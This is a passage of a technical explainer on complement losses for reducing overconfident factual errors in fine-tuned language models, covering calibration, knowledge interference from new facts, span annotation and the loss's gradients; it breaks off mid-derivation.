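# Complement losses against overconfident factual errors in fine-tuned language models

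## Why fine-tuned models state wrong facts with confidence, and how to check for it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model, one that has already learned from a very large body of text, on prompts paired with target answers. This training adjusts the model's parameters to make each piece of each target answer more probable. Developers use SFT to make a model follow instructions, keep to a format or work in a specialized field such as medicine. A well-documented side effect is that the model may give wrong answers to factual questions it answered correctly before, and may assign high probability to those wrong answers.

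A complement loss is an extra training term, used alongside ordinary SFT, that counteracts it on selected factual parts of the target answer by lowering the probability of the words in them. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) proposed it as a remedy for confident factual errors in *PRISM*, a Tencent paper that shares its name with several unrelated ones.

A complement loss makes sense as a remedy only if supervised fine-tuning causes the errors and the model is overconfident when it makes them. The evidence for these two claims comes mostly from separate experiments.

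### What the training loss rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

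In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, with sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai." Zhu doesn't exist, so no pretrained model can have learned this fact. Suppose that each city name is a single token and that there are only four possible cities, with logits of 2.0 for Cairo, 1.5 for Shanghai, 1.0 for Rotterdam and 0.5 for Boston. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, which is a sensible spread for a model with no information about Zhu.

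The label token is the token that the training answer has at a given position, in this case Shanghai. The SFT loss is the average, over the N tokens of the answer, of minus the logarithm of the label token's probability:

SFT loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(label token, given the prompt and the earlier label tokens)

At the birthplace token, the loss is −log 0.276, or 1.29. Its derivative with respect to the label token's logit is p − 1, so each training step pushes that logit up in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.72 at the start. After several passes over the data, the logit for Shanghai might be 5.0, with the other three unchanged. Its probability is then 0.93, the loss is 0.08, and the upward push has shrunk to 0.07.

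This arithmetic does not depend on where the person was actually born. Researchers often call the label token the "correct" or "ground-truth" token, but here "correct" means only that it matches the training answer. If the person who wrote the answer had put Cairo by mistake, the same steps would have pushed the probability of Cairo towards 1. Xu and colleagues start from this point and argue that training on such hard labels amplifies confident imitation of unsupported targets. The arithmetic supports their argument for the sentence in the training set, but it does not show what happens when someone asks the model about a different person, which is where the harm would occur.

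### Hallucination, calibration and a worked example

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. The term covers output that contradicts either a document supplied with the question or facts about the world. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on facts the model already has, deals only with contradictions of facts about the world. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses a still narrower definition, counting only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition isolates the damage done by supervised fine-tuning but excludes all errors on facts the model never had.

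Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them are right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compute it by sorting predictions into ten confidence bins of equal width, taking the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averaging the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

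ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Suppose a model answers ten questions about birthplaces, and the answers fall into three of the ten bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 5 | 0.95 | 3 of 5 (0.60) | 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.100 |
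| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 of 1 (0.00) | 0.35 | 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035 |

The ECE is 0.31. The model is right half the time, but its average confidence is 81%. A real test needs hundreds of answers, since a bin with one answer gives a poor estimate of accuracy. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it cannot distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one, and mean confidence should be reported with it. ECE can also improve when the number of right answers doesn't. If the top five answers had been at 0.65 confidence instead of 0.95, ECE would have been 0.16.

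### New facts damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran what became the standard experiment on this problem. They used closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, and varied how many of the training facts were new to the model. The models learned the new facts slowly, and as they did, their errors on facts they had previously known rose roughly linearly. Stopping training early or filtering out the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. *Stick to What You Know* has since reproduced the effect with open-domain instruction data.

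Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt and extended that experiment in 2026. They first sorted facts with SLiCK, a procedure from the 2024 work. The base model answers each question 20 times, each time with three randomly drawn worked examples in the prompt. A fact counts as highly known if the answer is always right, and as unknown if it never is. They left facts in the two intermediate grades, "maybe known" and "weakly known", out of the training set. The questions came from a public collection built on Wikipedia and covered facts such as the country a place is in or the language of an artwork.

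The training set held 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. A separate group of highly known facts, covering the same kinds of relation, was kept out of training to measure how fine-tuning affected existing knowledge. The main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, learned the question format in the first epoch or two (an epoch is one pass over the data) and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. The decline stopped once the model had finished learning them.

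| What the training changed | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters (standard SFT) | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All parameters, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

In the second row, fine-tuning on known facts alone left old knowledge intact, so the unknown facts caused the damage, not SFT itself. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended 11 to 12 points below the known-only condition.

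Self-distillation removes most of the loss in held-out accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one epoch on known facts, froze a copy as a "teacher", and continued training on the full mixture with a penalty for how far the model's next-token probabilities drifted from the teacher's. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalizing changes to the parameters or confining the update to small added matrices (the LoRA method) did much worse, with accuracy ending between 78% and 84%. In a follow-up with invented place names, applying the drift penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens gave nearly the full benefit, with a loss of about 3 points, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

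Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, also protected old facts, because the model learned almost nothing new. Across the subsets of parameters that the researchers tried, the model lost old knowledge roughly in proportion to how much new knowledge it learned. The recipe needs testing on the model at hand, because the paper is inconsistent about it. An appendix on the two larger models says that updating the whole attention block is not enough and that only updating a single projection inside it works, but the table it refers to shows the whole block doing at least as well as any single projection.

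Real instruction data rarely consists of bare facts, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on 229 well-known facts peaked at 86.9% under standard SFT and ended at 79.5%, a fall of 7.4 points. Self-distillation finished 1.7 points below the same peak, and attention-only training 0.9 points below. The base model's accuracy was about 82%, so standard SFT lowered it by 2.6 points overall, or about six questions. On AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of answers to 200 instructions, self-distillation scored 52.3%, standard SFT 50.5% and attention-only training 47.2%, with noise of one or two points. For ordinary instruction tuning of a small model, the effect is real but modest, and much of it appears only if training continues past the best epoch.

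### Which new facts do the harm

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations for why learning about one town can make a model's answer about another wrong. SFT may train the model to answer questions in general, whether or not it has the relevant fact. New facts may displace old ones because the model's storage capacity is limited. Or a new fact may interfere only with old facts that have similar internal representations.

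To separate these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million new facts lowered the score on held-out known facts by 39 points when the places had name-like names, while random identifiers lowered it by 4 points at most, at any scale. Names with some pieces swapped for random ones fell in between. At 10,000 facts, the loss was 2.1 points for pure identifiers, 3.8 for names with two pieces swapped, 7.2 for names with one swapped, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. The losses rose with the names' similarity to real cities inside the base model. Neither a general readiness to answer nor a lack of room for new facts predicts this pattern, because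 the number of facts and the form of the training were the same for every kind of name.

A simple model of memory shows how the interference could work. Treat the factual store as a matrix that maps a subject's internal representation, its key k, to the logits of possible answers. One training step on a new fact with answer a then changes the logit of any answer y for an old subject by

η × ⟨u(y), u(a) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(new), k(old)⟩

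where η is the learning rate, u(y) and u(a) are the output vectors of the two answers, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises "Greece" as an answer for Milan, and a random identifier, which overlaps less with Milan, raises it less. The account implies that facts with a thin lead over the runner-up should go first. They do: "maybe known" facts lost about 21 points in the small model, against 13 for highly known ones measured from the same starting point. Its makers offer it as a guide to the order of the effects and not to their size.

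Zucchet and colleagues had reached a compatible view in their experiments with biographies. When they fine-tuned a model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on people already in the pretraining data caused no such collapse. Attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a tiny network without attention reproduced the damage, which suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers.

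Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. In their experiments, training on unknown biographies weakened the model's attention to the person's name, and accuracy fell with it. Their evidence for this mechanism is largely correlational, and the table above fits the feed-forward account better, since training the feed-forward layers alone reproduced the entire loss. Their other finding matters more for preparing data. When every fact of one type, such as which university a person attended, was new to the model, accuracy on that type fell by more than half for people the model knew. Even a small number of such facts reduced accuracy markedly. Keeping known examples of the same type in the training data made the drop smaller.

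These results fit a little awkwardly with the idea behind a complement loss, which is that errors come from training targets that nothing supports. In the experiments with invented places, the errors came from targets that were new and resembled old ones, and it made almost no difference whether the answer was a real country, an invented one or a random code. A true, well-sourced fact would presumably interfere as much as a fabricated one. The two views may still describe different errors. Kaplan and colleagues measured only the loss of facts the model once had, so they would not have detected a model that had only become more likely to guess about unfamiliar people. Dang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues in which this seemed to happen. The fine-tuned models in that study responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they had seen for unfamiliar training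 examples.

### Does the model become more confident as well?

Experiments on forgetting mostly report accuracy alone, which doesn't show whether a model is overconfident. Some overconfidence exists before fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model during pretraining on 16,000 people who were absent from its data. The best prediction of such a person's birthplace is the overall distribution of birthplaces. If there were four equally common cities, that prediction would have an expected loss of log 4, or 1.39. A model that put 0.9 on one city at random and split the rest evenly would have an expected loss of 2.58. The real model's loss on absent people rose above that of the best prediction at about the time it began to recall facts about the people it had seen, which means it was guessing with too much confidence. Its guesses were still less confident on average than its answers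 about people in the data, so its confidence gave some information about whether it knew the answer.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) examines what SFT adds to this. It tests twelve ways of scoring confidence on six models of up to 14 billion parameters, across translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's output. Fine-tuning raised this score for most outputs, regardless of how their quality changed. In one case, a model correctly answered before SFT that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39. After SFT, it answered that lightning cannot, with a score of 0.70.

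From one epoch to the next, confidence rose for between 51% and 68% of test items, depending on the model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, 44.9% of the changes combined higher confidence with no gain in quality, and 8.3% combined higher confidence with a gain. But "no gain" includes answers that were right and stayed right. A stricter count, which includes only items whose confidence rose while their quality fell between the first epoch and the end of training, gives 51% for the same model and task but 2% for the older model Flan-T5. On translation, 80% of Flan-T5's changes were toward better output with less confidence.

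Calibration did not always get worse. Because translations are not simply right or wrong, the study replaces ECE with a ranking measure, which tracks how quickly the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the least confident ones are discarded. Across 216 combinations of model, task and score, this measure got worse in 112 and better in 104. Of the statistically significant changes, 47 were improvements and 43 were declines. SFT therefore tends to raise the probability of what a model writes, but it is about as likely to improve as to worsen how well the model's confidence separates good output from bad, so this has to be measured each time.

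Calibration error rises more uniformly in comparisons of released models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.8% before tuning and 71.7% after it, while its ECE, computed from answer probabilities, rose from 4.4% to 21.3%. Across six models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that ECE rose by an average of 13 points and accuracy by 3.7 points. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of SFT, because companies usually follow it with training on human preferences and other steps before release. They do show that confidence can change substantially while accuracy barely changes. The result also depends on how confidence is measured. When Proskurina and colleagues asked Qwen to state its confidence in words,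 its calibration error on the same test fell after tuning, from 40.8% to 29.8%.

### The check to run first

Anyone considering a complement loss can check with fairly little effort whether their model has the problem the loss is meant to fix. They can collect factual questions of the kind the model will face, put them to the base model under several prompts, and keep those it answers reliably, leaving out any fact that also occurs in the SFT data. They can then ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the remaining questions in the same format. The format matters, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that adding the chat template alone raised ECE by a further 2.7 points.

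A third model, fine-tuned on the same data without the unknown facts, makes the result much easier to interpret. Selecting questions that the base model gets right inflates the base model's score, so almost any further training will look harmful by comparison. The third model doesn't have that advantage. A second set of questions, which the base model answers correctly only some of the time, is also useful because accuracy on them tends to fall further and sooner.

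Reading a fine-tuned model's answers can show whether a drop in its score reflects lost knowledge. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before and now failed. In 77.3% of them, the output was too long or in the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the failures. A marking scheme that accepts paraphrases, and a second run with worked examples, would have shown that most of these failures were not lost knowledge.

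The check should also measure how confident each model is in its wrong answers, using the probability it gave to the tokens that state the fact, such as the name of the city. Averaging over all of each model's errors can mislead, because the fine-tuned model's errors may include easy questions that the base model got right. A safer method is to compare the two models on questions that both get wrong, and to examine separately those that only the fine-tuned model gets wrong. The check should also test whether the fine-tuned model is still less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. Both measurements are needed because one can improve while the other worsens. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made two families of coding models more confident in programs that failed, yet in one family confidence went from a slightly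 misleading guide to correctness to a slightly useful one.

A complement loss is the wrong remedy in several cases. If the fine-tuned model does as well as the base model on known facts and is no more confident when wrong, its errors were there before SFT, and changing the SFT loss addresses the wrong stage of training. If the drop in accuracy on known facts disappears with worked examples in the prompt, the problem is format, and lowering the probability of names and dates will not fix it. If the model has lost known facts but is no more confident in its wrong answers, it is forgetting without becoming overconfident, and direct evidence supports self-distillation or freezing some of the parameters. If the unfamiliar facts in the training answers are true and the developer wants the model to learn them, a term that lowers their probability works against the purpose of the training. A complement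 loss is therefore a candidate only when SFT has made the model more confident in its wrong answers and the training data contains claims that nobody needs it to learn.

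## Marking factual spans and scoring their risk

A complement loss applied to a whole answer would just cancel part of ordinary SFT. Xu and colleagues therefore mark the factual spans in each training answer, which state checkable facts such as names, dates or numbers. They also give each sentence a risk score, which sets how strongly the loss acts on the marked tokens in that sentence.

### From chat logs to marked spans

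The data comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between members of the public and chatbots, collected from two websites between April and August 2023. A cleaned version drops text that is repetitive, redacted or not in English, and replaces the chatbots' answers with new ones from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Xu and colleagues make single-turn examples by pairing a user's instruction with the new answer. The smaller models therefore learn to imitate DeepSeek-V3, including its errors. The answers probably also contain many true facts that are stored in DeepSeek-V3 but not in a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

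Xu and colleagues first cut each answer at sentence boundaries into chunks of at most 200 tokens. From each chunk they extract atomic facts, which are minimal statements that can be true or false on their own. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two atomic facts. If a fact relies on something in an earlier chunk or in the user's instruction, they link the two. They then match each fact to the tokens that express it, including its verb as well as names and numbers. Finally, they discard examples whose annotations fail to parse.

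This leaves 265,568 training examples with 3,291,756 atomic facts, 867,202 links and 3,136,976 marked spans. The average answer has about twelve facts and three links. There are about 155,000 fewer spans than facts, although the method calls for at least one span per fact, so some facts must share a span or have none. Xu and colleagues call these examples "verified instances", but they mention filtering out only parsing failures, not false statements.

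### How risk passes from one sentence to the next

The risk score r runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means weaker support. Because a false premise can spoil the sentences that build on it, a sentence also takes on the risk of any sentence it directly depends on:

effective risk = the highest of the sentence's own r and the r of each sentence it directly depends on

support weight w = 1 − effective risk

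Suppose a training answer contains a short biography of a botanist. Reference works agree on her year of birth but not on her birthplace.

| Sentence | Depends on | Own risk r | Effective risk | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ilse Varga was born in Graz in 1931. | none | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2. She taught botany at the university in her home town. | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3. The university named its herbarium after her. | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

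If Varga was really born in Linz, sentence 2 refers to the wrong university, so it makes sense for that sentence to inherit the 0.8. Sentence 3 is then about the wrong university too. But the formula goes back only one step and uses sentence 2's own score of 0.1, not the 0.8 it inherited, so sentence 3 keeps its low risk unless the annotation also links it directly to sentence 1.

The score is too broad to separate facts within a sentence. The year 1931 is well supported, but it gets the same score as the doubtful birthplace in its sentence. The penalty at a marked token has a strength of 1 − w if two gates based on the model's current probabilities let it through, so "Graz" and "1931" would both receive a weight of 0.8.

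### Whether a claim is supported and whether the model knows it

A risk score can reflect whether evidence supports a claim or whether the claim is already part of the base model's knowledge. Xu and colleagues define risk by support, but they justify their method partly with research on model knowledge, including the 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues.

To test whether a claim has support, someone has to look for sources. To test whether the model knows it, they have to question the base model repeatedly without sources, as the SLiCK procedure does, or probe it claim by claim, as the Recall Rewrite method does. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes FAITH, a training method that separates what the model knows from what it answers. FAITH samples several answers to each training question and measures how consistent they are. It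 then sorts the question into one of four states, according to whether the model seems to have the knowledge and whether its answer reflects it.

For a complement loss, the useful division is between support and knowledge:

| | Base model already gives this answer | Base model does not give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence supports the claim** | The penalty weakens a correct answer that the model had before training. | The penalty slows the learning of a true fact. |
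| **Evidence does not support the claim** | The penalty weakens an existing belief, which helps if the belief is false and does harm if the checker missed the evidence. | The penalty makes SFT less likely to teach an unfounded claim, as intended. |

The penalty does the clearest harm when it falls on a true claim that the model already knows. Suppose the base model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 as Marie Curie's birthplace, and the annotation wrongly marks the claim as risky. The upward push from SFT is only 0.05, which does little to offset the penalty. One of the gates may make this worse, because it applies the penalty only to tokens that are already the model's top choice. Known facts meet that condition from the first training step, whereas many unknown ones will meet it only once the model has begun to learn them.

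A score based on support gives a low risk to a true fact that is new to the model, so the loss does not act on it. Even perfect support labels would therefore not prevent the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

### What is missing from the account of the labels

Xu and colleagues do not name the model that extracted the facts, explain how they scored risk or what evidence they used, or give any measure of accuracy. They also do not report how many spans were high-risk, so the penalty could have applied to a small fraction of the marked tokens or to most of them. In their method section they assign risk to sentences, but when they describe a comparison method that leaves risky spans out of the SFT loss, they refer to a score for each span. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose whether to score sentences or spans.

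It is also unclear what counts as support. The links trace facts to earlier parts of the answer or to the user's instruction, and Xu and colleagues present it as an advantage that training needs no external retrieval. They count 324,310 facts supported by the user's input, about a tenth of the total. If "supported" means supported within the conversation, a true fact from the model's memory could count as unsupported, and true, known facts could make up much of what the loss penalizes. If the annotator checked claims against outside sources, that share would be smaller. Xu and colleagues list more reliable extraction and verification as future work.

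### How reliable automatic labels are

Extracting the claims is the easiest part. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original, and 13 others needed surrounding text to make sense. However, *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a model may correct a false statement while extracting it. If an answer gives the wrong birth date and the extracted claim gives the right one, the checker will approve the claim, and the error in the training text will go unmarked.

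Matching claims back to tokens is harder, because a rewritten claim no longer matches the original words. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, avoid this by labeling names, dates and citations in place. They have Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each one, and they discard any labeled span that does not match the original text word for word. They need this rule because the annotator sometimes flags text that is not in the answer. In one case it rejected an investment amount that the answer had not mentioned.

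Even a correctly placed span can be too wide. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the final token, "02", may be wrong. Their detector can learn to focus on that token, but a complement loss spread over the span would also lower the probability of "born" and "in". Some errors have no single wrong word. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real but the claim may still be false, so their annotator marks the whole phrase. For a complement loss, it seems safest to mark only the tokens that determine which name or number the answer gives, and to leave out the remaining tokens of a word once the first has determined it, because penalizing those may teach the model to misspell.

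The least reliable step is judging whether a claim is true. Models do this fairly well when they are given the right source. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the passage containing the answer and compared its error spans with those of three people on 100 examples. The model's spans had a 71.0% overlap with the pooled human spans, compared with 76.8% among the people themselves.

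Results are weaker when the model must rely on its own knowledge. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted factual errors in text and asked 14 models to find them. They scored the marked spans by F1, which combines the share of flagged spans that are errors with the share of errors found. On English text, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about 85% accurate at deciding whether a passage contained an error and had a span F1 of 73%. The next best had a span F1 of 60%, and the other twelve were below 48%. Web search improved the results of the five models tested with it. Newer models may do better, but the gap between noticing an error and locating it matters here because the loss requires the location.

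Small detectors trained for the task can also miss errors, especially contradictions of the source. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) tested several on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked the unsupported spans. The best F1 was 64.4% on question answering and 47.6% on summaries. When they checked their own detector by hand, they found that it missed 12 of 71 words that stated something absent from the source, but 32 of 41 that contradicted the source. A wrong date or birthplace is often a contradiction.

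The human labels used to evaluate all these scores are imperfect. A revised version of RAGTruth described in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) differs from the original in 1,546 cases, 676 of which had no marked error in the original. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) judged 216 model annotations of errors in data summaries and of propaganda techniques in news articles, and found 49.5% fully correct. Of 108 annotations by paid workers on the data summaries, they found 45.3% correct.

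Models also tend to flag too much. Kasner and colleagues saw them mark rounded numbers as errors, and in the hand check for *LEMON* (2026), false alarms were the main fault and clear misses were rare. False alarms are worse than misses for a complement loss, because a missed false claim only gets ordinary SFT, while a false alarm makes the loss train the model against a true claim.

Obeso and colleagues' annotator found 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unaltered entities. If 100 of every 1,000 factual spans in a training set were false, an annotator with those rates would flag about 81 of the false spans and 142 of the 900 true ones, so 64% of the penalized spans would be true. If 210 of the 1,000 were false, the share would still be 42%. The share of penalized spans that are true rises as the training answers contain fewer errors.

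### A hand audit before training

A developer can estimate the share of wrong labels by checking a random sample by hand. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise sampling whole sentences or larger units, because spans in the same sentence tend to be right or wrong together. They calculate that if 10% of labels are wrong, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points and a sample of 200 gives 3.75. Testing whether a model can stand in for human annotators usually takes only 50 to 100 items, according to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

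A reasonable audit would take 200 sentences that the loss would penalize, each from a different answer, and 100 that it would not. Two people should check each sentence without seeing its risk score, with a third to settle disagreements. The second checker is worth the expense because trained annotators in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two agreed. The checkers should also agree in advance on which sources count and on a reference date. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source or the model acting as judge affected factuality scores more than any of the five training methods they compared.

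Annotators will be unable to settle some claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading social media posts. The annotators could not settle 29% of the claims from the evidence, although nearly every claim had candidate sources, and another 9% were opinions or otherwise impossible to evaluate. Obeso and colleagues count unsettled claims as hallucinations, which is a cautious choice for a warning system. In a complement loss, the same choice could penalize many true but obscure facts. The audit should therefore label these claims "undecidable", and the loss should skip them unless the developer wants the model to hesitate about them.

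Among the 200 penalized sentences, a sentence counts as an error if any penalized span in it states a supported fact. A tolerable limit might be 10%, though this is a judgment, since no experiment has measured how many false alarms the loss can tolerate. The developer would accept the labels only if 12 or fewer of the 200 sentences are errors. Labels with a true error rate of 10% would pass this test only about 3% of the time, while labels with a true rate of 5% would pass about 80% of the time. The 100 unpenalized sentences show how many false claims the annotation misses, and the limit for these misses can be looser.

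The sentence about Varga's birth would fail this audit because of the year, so a developer should score each span separately before starting. If the labels still fail, the developer can restrict the penalty to claims that a source contradicts, or require two different models to agree on each flag. Questioning the base model about the flagged claims and exempting those it answers reliably would protect true facts it already knows, but would also exempt its existing misconceptions. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim, so auditing 300 sentences with one claim each would cost about $2,250. Checking all 3.29 million facts in the PRISM data at that price would cost nearly $25 million.

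## The complement loss and where it sends probability

Xu and colleagues add the complement loss, −log(1 − p), to the ordinary SFT loss at each marked token that passes the gates, where p is the model's probability for the label token. The term grows with p, from 0.11 at p = 0.1 to 4.6 at p = 0.99, so training can reduce it only by lowering p. This moves probability to other tokens, but the formula does not depend on which of them is true.

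### Earlier uses of the same formula

Before PRISM, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) used the same formula to reduce repetitive text in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. When their conventionally trained model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They therefore lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared in the passage, and called the method unlikelihood training. At each position they excluded the label token from this penalty, so one part of the loss raised the label's probability while the other lowered the probability of different tokens. In PRISM, both parts act on the same token.

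Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019), in *NLNL*, applied the formula to image classifiers trained on unreliable labels and called it negative learning. If a picture of a dog carries the wrong label "car", they draw another label at random, such as "bird", and teach the classifier that the picture does not show a bird. With ten classes, the drawn label is the true one only one time in nine, so what the classifier is taught is usually true. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) applies the same method to training examples that it identifies as mislabeled.

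Both methods penalize something other than the training label, chosen in a way that makes it likely to be wrong. A complement loss penalizes the training label itself, so the annotation is the only evidence that the label is wrong.

*Complement Objective Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a different method with a similar name. The method adds a term that evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes, so that none of them stands out as a rival to the label. The term is meant to make the model more confident in the label and does not lower the label's probability. If the label is a false birthplace, the method would presumably strengthen the error.

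### How hard the loss pushes

The effect on each token follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). The softmax function makes p change by p(1 − p) per unit of the label token's logit, and by −p × p(k) per unit of the logit of another token k, whose probability is p(k). Multiplying gives the gradient:

label token: 1/(1 − p) × p(1 − p) = p

other token k: 1/(1 − p) × (−p × p(k)) = −p × p(k)/(1 − p)

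Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the label token's logit goes down in proportion to p, and every other logit goes up in proportion to p × p(k)/(1 − p). Kim, Yun and colleagues published this gradient for image classifiers in *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels* (2021). Xu and colleagues derive it again for language models and multiply it by the token's risk weight.

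They add that the factor 1/(1 − p) makes the correction stronger when the model is highly confident. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor grows from 2 to 100, but the push on the label token's logit grows only from 0.5 to 0.99 times the token's weight, and it can never exceed that weight. The factor only determines how the upward push is divided among the other tokens. Their fractions p(k)/(1 − p) add up to one, so together they receive a push of p times the weight.

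The same change in the logits also lowers p less as p approaches 1. If the other tokens' shares of the remaining probability are held fixed, a small step lowers p by an amount proportional to p²(1 − p). This amount is largest at p = 2/3 and is about a fifteenth of that maximum at p = 0.99, so the loss on its own is slow to correct errors to which the model assigns a probability near 1.

The remark is more accurate as a comparison with SFT. The SFT loss pushes the label token's logit up by 1 − p and each other token's logit down by p(k). The complement loss reverses these pushes and multiplies them by p/(1 − p). Before any weighting, the two losses push equally hard at p = 0.5, and the complement push is 99 times as large at p = 0.99. Almost all of that difference comes from the SFT push shrinking as p rises.

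### Where the label token settles

The balance between the two terms depends on the effective weight λ′, which measures the strength of the complement term relative to the SFT term at one token. Xu and colleagues average the SFT loss over all N(sft) tokens of the answer and the complement loss over only the N(fact) marked ones, which gives

λ′ = λ × (1 − w) × N(sft)/N(fact)

where λ is the auxiliary weight and w is the support weight. If λ is 0.1, the effective risk is 0.4 and one token in three is marked, then λ′ is 0.12.

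The net upward push on the label token's logit is (1 − p) − λ′p. It reaches zero at the resting point

p* = 1/(1 + λ′)

The gradients on all the other logits also reach zero at p*. Training still raises the label token's logit below p* and lowers it above p*.

| Effective weight λ′ | Resting point p* | Left for all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

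Xu and colleagues publish the gradients but not the resting point, which follows from setting the combined gradient to zero.

The complement loss therefore caps the model's confidence in a doubtful claim but does little to stop the model from learning it. Suppose the label token states an unsupported claim and starts at p = 0.05. With λ′ = 0.12, SFT pushes its logit up by 0.95 and the penalty pushes it down by 0.006. The gate, which exempts tokens below the model's top choice, removes even this small penalty. The model learns the claim at nearly full speed and slows down only as it approaches the cap of 89%. If the model always writes its most probable token, the cap doesn't change its answer, because the claim is still the most probable token at 89%.

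The combination can also be written as ordinary SFT with a variable multiplier. Because the complement gradient is the SFT gradient times −p/(1 − p), the two together equal the SFT gradient times

1 − λ′p/(1 − p)

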